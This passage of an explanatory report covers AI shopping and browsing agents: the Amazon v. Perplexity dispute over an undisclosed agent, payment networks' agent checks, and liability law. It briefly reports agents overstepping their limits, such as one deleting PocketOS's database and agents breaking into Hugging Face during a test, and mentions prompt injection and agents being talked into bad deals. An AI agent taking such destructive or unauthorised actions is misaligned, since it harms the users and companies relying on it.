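Of these measures, companies have fought most openly over whether agents identify themselves. Perplexity's Comet works like an ordinary browser on the user's own computer, with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the core of the dispute was that Perplexity chose not to use the "user-agent string", the line of text that programs send to websites, to show that an agent was active. With that information, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant.

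Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop using such agents in its store in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised its Comet agent as an ordinary Chrome user. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the agent's user-agent string after the block.

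Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), compared Perplexity to an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, so the parties argued about who was accessing Amazon's computers.

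Amazon argued that Perplexity was visiting its store, because Perplexity's servers directed an agent that chose its own steps. It relied on a 2016 case in which a company called Power Ventures was held responsible for messages it caused Facebook to send after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity argued that the user was the visitor. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. It also pointed out that its servers never contact Amazon's, since they receive only what is already on the user's screen.

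The trial judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and in March 2026 she temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's store. The appeals court suspended her order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, and overturned it on 4 August.

Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the appeals court acknowledges that neither side had a perfect precedent. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook. In another case, a browser add-on had passively recorded what Facebook users saw, but the Assistant does more. The court thought the clearest description of the system came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group that filed a brief for Perplexity with Mozilla and others. The court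 concluded that the user accesses Amazon and the Assistant is a tool. It added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, which the court considered too abstract. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

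The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. It also avoided deciding whether a customer's permission is enough, by holding that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The judges wrote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

### Why a deployer may prefer not to be recognised

The simplest reason to hide an agent is that a website can't easily block what it doesn't recognise. A shopping agent that doesn't work on Amazon is less useful, and its users may switch to one that does. If the Lisbon travel company identified its agent and the airline refused it, the company would lose customers to competitors whose agents look like people. The six agents in the Index that resemble ordinary browsers already have this advantage. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to identify their agents first, even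 if all would accept a rule that applied to everyone.

Websites may also block agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has sold its own agent products since 2025, so it would also be deciding whether to admit competitors. A law that required agents to identify themselves, but didn't limit why websites could refuse them, would give large shops an easy way to exclude rivals.

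Deployers may also worry about security, because a criminal whose website recognises an agent can show it a page that human visitors never see, with instructions written for that particular product.

These reasons don't apply equally to every website. Sites that want business from agents can use ChatGPT Agent's signature to admit it and turn away impostors, and OpenAI publishes guidance on how to do this. The signature also makes the agent easy to refuse, so signing is worthwhile only if enough sites welcome agents. Chan and colleagues proposed a separate entrance with faster access to provide that kind of reward.

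Hiding an agent also disadvantages its user, who may not know that it is hidden. If the agent orders the wrong television, the shop's records show her account and what looks like her own browser, so she may struggle to show that she didn't choose it herself. The deployer benefits from the sale and may never hear about the dispute.

Hiding does not always work either. Amazon blocked Comet without Perplexity's help in August 2025, at least briefly. But the trial judge noted that Amazon's employees spent numerous hours building tools to detect and block the agent. A small hotel could not afford that, so it would benefit more than Amazon from agents that identify themselves.

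### Since the Index closed

Some measures have spread since the end of 2025. The Index counted one agent that signs its requests, but that count is probably out of date, and Railway has made agents' deletions reversible. Such changes are hard to tally because companies make them one at a time, often after an accident.

In the largest new case on identification, by contrast, Amazon complains that an agent does not identify itself while browsing. The agent is Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its users, which Meta released in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and began blocking the agent on 20 September after Meta declined. Amazon also complains that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords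 or payment details, which are kept in secure storage. Both statements could be true, since an agent can use a stored password without the model ever receiving it. Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, argued that services which buy on customers' behalf should work openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. She compared these services and shops to food delivery apps and restaurants. The comparison supports Amazon's case if Muse is an intermediary business between the shop and the customer. If Muse is more like a browser, as Perplexity argued about Comet, a shop has less claim to be consulted.

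Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was following the route that the appeals court had left open. The message shows a drawback of Perplexity's successful argument that the user is the one who accesses the store, because the user is then also the one who breaks its rules.

Meanwhile, the lawsuit has continued. In August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court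 that was inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. That accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling applied only to the facts then before the court, and the judges expressly left open what they would decide if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant.

Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

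## What do payment networks check before they let an agent buy?

Amazon chose to block Muse. Other shops block agents by accident, because their fraud filters wrongly flag them as attacks. Visa, Mastercard and Google have therefore built ways for an agent to show a shop who operates it and what its user has allowed it to buy. The payment industry calls these checks "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks run on people who open accounts.

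### Why fraud filters block agents

Payment companies have spent about fifteen years learning to recognise criminals by their behaviour. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* lists signals they use, such as device details, typing speed and mouse movements. An agent produces few of the signals that mark a human customer. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* points out that an agent also looks like a bot attack or a hijacked account because it works at all hours, retries quickly when a step fails and heads straight for the checkout. Banks that can't see a reason for such activity tend to decline more payments.

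In *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce*, Visa risk officer Lobo (2025) notes that a shop protects itself by blocking a criminal's program but loses a sale if it blocks a customer's agent. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says shops need to know whether an agent is legitimate or a malicious bot, whether the customer authorised the purchase, and whether the agent followed her instructions correctly, according to Digital Commerce 360. The networks' checks are good at recognising agents but much weaker at showing that an agent did what its user wanted.

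### Tokens, signatures and mandates

A card network passes payment requests between a shop's bank and the customer's bank and sets rules for both. Agent Pay, which Mastercard (2025) announced that April, is open only to registered and verified agents. The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. The token can also carry limits. Mastercard's May 2026 report, *The race for intent, consent*, gives the example "groceries, under $200, from these three merchants". If something goes wrong, the customer's bank can cancel the token without replacing the card.

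Visa (2025) followed in October with the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare. Both this protocol and the framework for shops that Mastercard announced the same week use Web Bot Auth's signed web requests. A Visa-approved agent's request indicates that the agent intends to buy or look up a product, and whether its user already has an account with the shop. It may also include payment details. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa also marks agents' purchases with a separate identifier so banks can apply different risk rules to them.

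Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, records a customer's permission for an agent to buy. More than 60 companies supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, uses two signed mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. A customer who is present signs mandates for a specific basket, while one who wants the agent to buy in her absence signs "open" mandates, which contain only limits and which the agent later completes.

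The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, which is a stronger assumption than many companies make about the agents in their consumer products. Ordinary program code, not a language model, must check the mandates and run the screen where the customer approves them. A hijacked agent could therefore request a payment but could not approve a new limit in the customer's name.

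In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a record format that links a customer's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. Fourez (2026) claims in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that such a record will let everyone settle disputes quickly and fairly. But the specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), was still a draft in April and does not cover dispute resolution.

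### A jacket for up to $150

Suppose a customer asks a registered agent to buy a blue waterproof jacket for up to $150 from either of two outdoor shops. Everyone involved uses AP2 and Verifiable Intent as their designers describe them.

Before the agent can buy anything, the customer enrols her card. A credential provider, such as her bank or a digital wallet company, issues a signed credential that links the card to a secret key on her phone. The credential lasts about a year.

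The agent then turns her request into a list of limits, which her phone displays. She approves them with her fingerprint, the phone signs the open mandates, and she can put the phone away. The mandates specify the two shops and the $150 maximum, and they include the agent's key so that no other agent can use them. They last between 24 hours and 30 days.

At the first shop, the agent signs its web requests and the shop's systems recognise it as registered. It chooses a jacket for $139, including delivery, and the shop sends back a signed description of the basket. The agent then signs two documents, each valid for about five minutes. It uses one to tell the shop that it accepts the basket and the other to ask the payment companies to pay $139. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the basket, so if anyone altered the basket, the hash would no longer match.

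The credential provider compares the $139 with the customer's limit and issues a token for the purchase. The shop checks that it is one of the two shops she named and that the basket hasn't changed. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the issuer approves or declines the charge. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt. If the jacket had cost $162, the credential provider should have refused the payment or sent the agent back to her for approval.

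| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment credential | The provider linked this card to this phone | Whether she wants any particular purchase |
| Open mandates | Somebody approved these limits on her phone, for this agent | Whether she understood them |
| Signed web requests | They came from a registered agent | What the agent may buy |
| Shop's signed basket | The shop offered this item at this price | Whether the shop described it truthfully |
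| Agent's signed documents | The agent accepted this basket | Whether it chose the right jacket |
| Receipts | The shop and the processor accepted the order | Whether the jacket arrived |

Each company receives only the parts it needs. For example, the shop does not need to learn that the customer would have paid $150, and the payment companies do not need to see every item in a basket. This protects her privacy but leaves the evidence spread across several companies. In a dispute, somebody would have to collect the checkout records from the agent or the shop and the payment records from the credential provider, the network or the processor, then confirm that the hashes match. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how to retrieve them.

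### What a valid purchase leaves open

A customer may receive a jacket in the wrong colour even when all the records are in order. Under Verifiable Intent, a computer can enforce limits on the amount and the shop, but colour, size and brand are only descriptions. AP2 can also restrict an agent to exact product codes if the customer supplies them. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request may ask the customer to return and confirm.

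The agent drafts the mandate, so it can also introduce errors at the start. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat the task back to the customer. If the agent has misread her request and she approves without looking closely, she signs a mandate that contains the mistake.

Signed mandates give some protection against manipulation. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes them as a defence against prompt injections that alter an agent's instructions on the way to a shop. They don't prevent someone from talking an agent into a bad deal within its limits. The pointless $150 deposit that an agent paid in Wu and colleagues' scam experiment would have passed this customer's spending check, although her list of two shops would have blocked it. Mastercard's report cites a viral video in which an agent agrees to pay $400 for a loaf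 of bread. A price limit would have prevented that purchase, but not a smaller overpayment within the limit.

A customer's limits can also fail if the agent uses them more than once. If it showed the same open mandate to both shops, each would see a valid order for one jacket. AP2 forbids this unless the earlier attempt has failed, but the rule relies on the agent, which the protocol otherwise distrusts, so the credential provider or the network would have to notice the duplicate. The specification also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, and Otsuka and colleagues found that no deployed standard could verify such a chain.

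Other failures become visible only across many purchases. Mastercard's report describes a warning from the International Monetary Fund that agents built on similar models may all buy the same things at once and cause sudden surges in demand. Each purchase could still be within the mandate set by the agent's owner.

Visa's vetting at registration can establish who runs an agent, but not what the agent will do outside the shop, such as whether it will leak a shopping list to a colleague or delete an inbox. *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* reports that Visa's head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, told PYMNTS that agents need some form of continuous validation, but the checks he described are for payments.

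### Who pays for the green jacket?

American law is fairly clear about who bears the loss when a thief uses a stolen card number. It limits what the customer loses to an unauthorised payment, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The financial institution reimburses the rest if the customer reports the theft properly.

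The customer with the green jacket is in a weaker position because she gave the agent permission to pay. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit card payments. If she gives an agent her credentials so that it can pay for things, its payments are presumed authorised, even when it goes beyond what she intended, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. She could change that for later payments by telling her bank that she has withdrawn the permission.

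CBA, an association whose members are mostly large financial institutions, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make". The caution is sensible because the rule concerns credentials that a customer gives to another person, and a court would have to decide whether software, or the company behind it, counts as that person. A token tied to one agent and limited to $150 also differs from a card number given away without conditions.

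Banks can't use a contract to make customers bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. That protection does little for customers, however, if the law treats the agent's payment as authorised.

Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that oversteps its instructions. But the customer can still dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She would normally try to return the jacket first, and if that failed she could ask for a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses the payment. According to Mondaq's analysis, the shop is likely to bear the loss in practice, even though it may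 have sent exactly what the agent ordered.

Intent records therefore help shops show that the customer approved a purchase. They help the customer if her agent paid $162 against a limit of $150, because the payment companies should have stopped the purchase. They may count against her if the agent bought the wrong jacket for $139, within the limit. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* predicts that the party that can reconstruct events precisely will be in the best position. A customer without access to her agent's logs can rarely do that.

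American Express has promised to cover some of these losses. It can do this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of the cards on its own network, while they rely on other banks to issue cards. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error if the agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must first try to return the item where possible, and claims may fail if the request used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice". The framework for sending those instructions had no live integrations when it came out in October 2026.

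The other networks have written rules for agent companies but have not settled who bears the losses. Visa requires these companies to register, verify their users' instructions, enforce spending limits and keep records. According to Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, Visa's rules of October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents. Worldpay considers the split of losses between shop, issuer and agent platform largely unresolved outside straightforward fraud. Mastercard's report leaves open who should bear the loss when an agent keeps to the terms of a mandate but does something its user never thought she had approved.

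European law gives the customer stronger initial protection. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Her payment provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that somebody used her card does not necessarily prove that she consented. She can lose these protections through fraud or gross negligence, and a bank might argue that giving an agent her login details was negligent.

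It is unclear whether consent to "a jacket for up to $150" covers the jacket an agent picks three days later. PSD2 generally requires a customer's approval of an online payment to be tied to a specific amount and payee, which suits a basket she has just seen better than an open mandate with a maximum price and two possible shops. Some payments are exempt, including some that the shop initiates, but Verifiable Intent does not claim to comply with the directive. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*, but one payment could not test how a dispute would end. Chargeflow reports that in November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules on contracts made by agents, but these are not yet law.

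### How much do agents buy?

Agents account for about 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to Mastercard's report. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup let agents use their cards with the customer's permission. Payment executives told the newspaper that agent transactions are likely to become more common.

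Visa launched its protocol with the claim that AI-driven traffic to American retail websites had risen by over 4,700% in a year. That figure comes from Adobe and counts visits from AI services, so it includes people who followed a chatbot's link and did their own buying. OpenAI started letting customers buy inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and scaled this back by March 2026, after shops complained that few users completed a purchase. Mastercard reports that in a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, only about one in ten would let an agent buy on its own.

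The evidence on fraud is even weaker. According to figures Mastercard cites, 78% of financial institutions expect agents to increase fraud significantly, and 85% think their current systems and plans are insufficient. These figures are only expectations, and they appear in a report by a company that sells fraud protection to such institutions. Neither Visa's nor Mastercard's launch announcement gives a rate of fraud or disputes for agent purchases, which would show whether the new checks work.

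### Private rules ahead of public ones

Payment networks have moved faster than most lawmakers. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The EU's postponed logging duties would probably not cover a shopping agent. FBT Gibbons argues that private choices like Visa's will determine how companies classify and dispute agents' purchases long before courts or legislatures resolve the legal questions.

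The networks moved quickly for commercial reasons. A disputed payment usually comes to light within weeks and costs a particular company money, so shops and banks want to know which agent made it. By contrast, the logistics company whose hiring agent stopped advertising in outlying towns faces no chargeback. A network can also enforce its rules without a court, by imposing fines or refusing to register an agent. Where errors cost an identifiable company money, businesses have built identifiers, limits and logs of the kind that Chan and colleagues proposed.

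The companies that set these rules also stand to profit from them. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to own the rules for authorising agents. In its own report, Mastercard expects the advantage to go to whoever can set and enforce them. If most shops accepted only agents on a network's registry, a small developer could lose its business because the network refused to list its agent, without any court reviewing the decision. The networks have published their protocols, and Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. An open format makes it easier for rivals to issue valid mandates, but each shop and bank still decides whose agents to trust.

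Banks have mixed motives too. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that use customers' card details, according to people Mint spoke to. JPMorgan and other large banks have also restricted agents' access to deposit accounts, citing the safety of personal information. Economists and analysts have suggested that the banks may also worry that agents would move customers' savings to banks that pay more interest. The security concern is reasonable, but the restrictions also protect the banks' deposits.

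The larger weakness is that the checks cover only registered agents on participating networks. A customer can still type her card number into an agent outside those networks. Executives at other large banks told Mint that finding and stopping such agents is close to impossible. CBA also warns that agents may start using new payment systems with fewer consumer protections.

These checks don't cover actions that involve no payment, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. When the Lisbon agent pays the hotel, a wallet company, a network and a bank can each check the amount, but none of them will know if the agent then sends the traveller's passport number to a stranger.

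## Who is legally answerable when an agent causes harm?

If the stranger uses that passport number to borrow money in the traveller's name, the traveller will want somebody to compensate her. Lawyers looking for guidance often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, although it concerns a chatbot rather than an agent.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied in time and later sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. Air Canada admitted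 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference in fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He added that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

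As Business Law Today points out, this was not a court decision, so judges can use it as an example but don't have to follow it. It also rests on the law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that a business owed her a duty of care and carelessly gave her false information, and that she lost money by reasonably relying on it. The chatbot only gave information. Moffatt read the answer, decided to fly and bought the tickets. When an agent books the wrong flight by itself, the customer may never have received a false statement to rely on, and would then need a different legal basis for her claim.

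The case also involved only one company. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and nobody asked whether a supplier should share the cost.

### Laws already in force

American agency law does not count a computer program as an agent, as Kolt explained. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, concludes that a company is still responsible for what its program does, because a program that isn't an agent is an instrument of whoever uses it. Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no person reviewed the deal.

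A victim seeking compensation usually has to rely on older rules about negligence and defective products. In a negligence claim, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognises. In a product claim, she must persuade the court that the software is a product and that it was defective or lacked proper warnings.

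Some American courts have been open to such arguments. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, which made the companion chatbot that the 14-year-old boy had become attached to. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's "agent". On that theory, applicants rejected by the logistics company's system could sue the software's maker as well as the employer. Both rulings only let the cases continue and did not decide whether the companies were at fault.

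Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument Rivers thought Air Canada was making. The law doesn't give victims a new right to sue, and defendants can still raise other defences, such as that the AI did not cause the harm or that the victim shares the blame. It applies to both developers and deployers, but doesn't settle how they should divide the cost.

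The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Dickinson Wright says these include careless data security and exaggerated claims about an AI product's safety or accuracy. The FTC could therefore act against a travel company that advertised its agent as error-free, even before a customer lost money. Keith reports in *Panel* (2026) that Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel in October 2026 that the legal focus would be on the company's conduct rather than on the model. However, customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it.

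The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which may include the company that trained an agent's model. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through each member state's implementing laws.

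It lets individuals claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they did not use for work, but not for purely financial loss. A European who lost a private inbox to a faulty agent might have a claim, but PocketOS would not, because it is a company and the data it lost was business records.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before use, have people check the results regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally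 binding, but the law it explains is, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

We can learn little about agents from the CMA's fines so far. By mid-November 2026, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under powers it gained in April 2025 and imposed about £12 million in fines, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026). The settled cases it describes concern pricing and sales tactics, such as countdown timers for offers that didn't really end. The CMA has named AI products as a new area of focus, but it is hard to say how it would treat a company that had tested its agent properly and still harmed customers.

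The CMA has used softer methods with Meta. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that consumer law applied to such agents and that their terms must be fair. Meta had changed Muse's consumer terms after talks with the regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Meta agreed to the change, and the CMA has not found that it broke the law.

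### Lawsuits, enquiries and bills after the break-ins

These laws deal mostly with customers. Hugging Face and the other victims of the 2026 break-ins would look first to computer crime law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue. But the Act generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

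Two lawsuits against OpenAI avoid part of this problem by also relying on broader laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. Dickinson Wright's account, from November, mentions no ruling in either case, so the claims against OpenAI remain allegations.

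On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

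Under the bill, a developer's liability would depend on whether it took reasonable care given what it knew, rather than on whether it meant to break in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the agents attacking Hugging Face could hack, because it was measuring their ability to do so. The argument would be about its safeguards, including the decision to continue a test after an alert on 27 June.

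The part about operators is harder to interpret because recklessness normally describes a person who knows of a risk and ignores it, and a court would have to decide what it means for software. Hawley's own outline of the plan, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, applies the word to the companies that design agents and the users who deploy them, which avoids this difficulty.

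The bill is a proposal and may not become law. In November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes", and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Speakers on the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They found cases especially difficult when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified a freely available model.

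Two other Senate proposals deal with harm to users. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give agents legal duties of loyalty to the consumers they serve, similar to the duty Kolt discusses. Goodman explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that it would also require platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit agents that customers choose, on fair terms. Under that requirement, Amazon would have had less freedom to block Comet and Muse. Warner released the proposal in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which invites comment before a bill is introduced. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let victims sue AI companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

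Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), confirmed in October 2026 that it had made enquiries about the break-ins with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, the government's own testing institute. It wants to establish what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time. The enquiries were still open then, and the ICO has published no finding against any of the four. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". His statement applies the principle of AB 316 to data protection, but as a regulator's view of existing law.

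The ICO also asked companies and experts how organisations manage these risks. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO suggests in the accompanying document that deployers register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions. This would serve the same function within a company as identity binding does between companies. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects the ICO to publish guidance in spring 2027.

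The table compares how much each measure would help two victims: a traveller whose agent booked the wrong dates and a company that someone else's agent hacked.

| Measure | Status | Traveller with the wrong dates | Hacked company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Removes one defence | Removes one defence |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No help, since she lost only money | No help, since only individuals can claim |
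| UK consumer law | In force; the CMA's guidance on agents is not binding | Strong help | No help |
| UK data protection law | In force; the ICO's enquiries have produced no findings | Helps only if someone misused her data | Helps only if the hack exposed personal data |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026, not law | No help, since it covers only hacking | Strong help |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | Possible help, through the agent's duties to her | No help |

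No measure in the table strongly helps both. Legislators have so far treated a consumer's bad purchase and an agent's break-in as separate problems, even though a company's failure to supervise its agent may cause both.

### How contracts move the cost to business customers

Several companies are usually behind an agent, and their contracts affect which of them pays for harm. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Lawmakers are meanwhile proposing more liability for the businesses that run agents, so the firm sees those businesses as under pressure from both sides.

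A contract like this binds only the companies that agreed to it. It cannot take away a consumer's claim against the travel company, but it can prevent the travel company from recovering the money from the AI company.

There is a reasonable case for such terms, because the AI company sees only separate requests from the travel company and doesn't control which tools the agent has or when the agent must ask for approval. Railway's hosting system and PocketOS's broad access token did much to make the PocketOS deletion possible, and the company that trained the model controlled neither. But a deployer can't inspect or repair the model. If an update makes the model worse at reading dates, the travel company may learn about it only from customers' complaints, and it would still have to pay under a "solely responsible" term.

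Some laws divide duties more evenly. Under the EU AI Act and a Colorado law on automated decisions, the developer may be responsible for testing, technical documentation and instructions, while the deployer decides how to use the system and informs the people it affects. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, advises companies to write this division into their contracts, because the division depends on each company's role. The travel company might count as both developer and deployer.

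Mayer Brown also recommends listing what an agent may do without approval, what it may do only with approval and what it must never do. The contract could then treat any action outside those permissions as a breach, giving the customer a claim. A standard limit on liability may already cover such actions, in which case the customer could recover only up to that limit. The same contract can require spending caps, rollback and detailed logs. Chan and colleagues proposed these technical measures, but here the customer asks for them to protect itself.

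Contracts for agents need a separate clause on updates. Legal 500 gives the example of a shop that is happy for a supplier's agent to check the status of orders but wants to assess it again before it can arrange refunds. If the supplier has a general right to update its service, it might be able to add that feature without asking. An update can also change which laws apply. For example, an assistant that explains household spending may need a financial regulator's authorisation once it starts recommending loans.

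A large bank can probably negotiate terms like these, but a small travel company renting a model through an API will more likely have to accept the provider's standard terms or not use the model.

### Where a claim over the Lisbon trip stops

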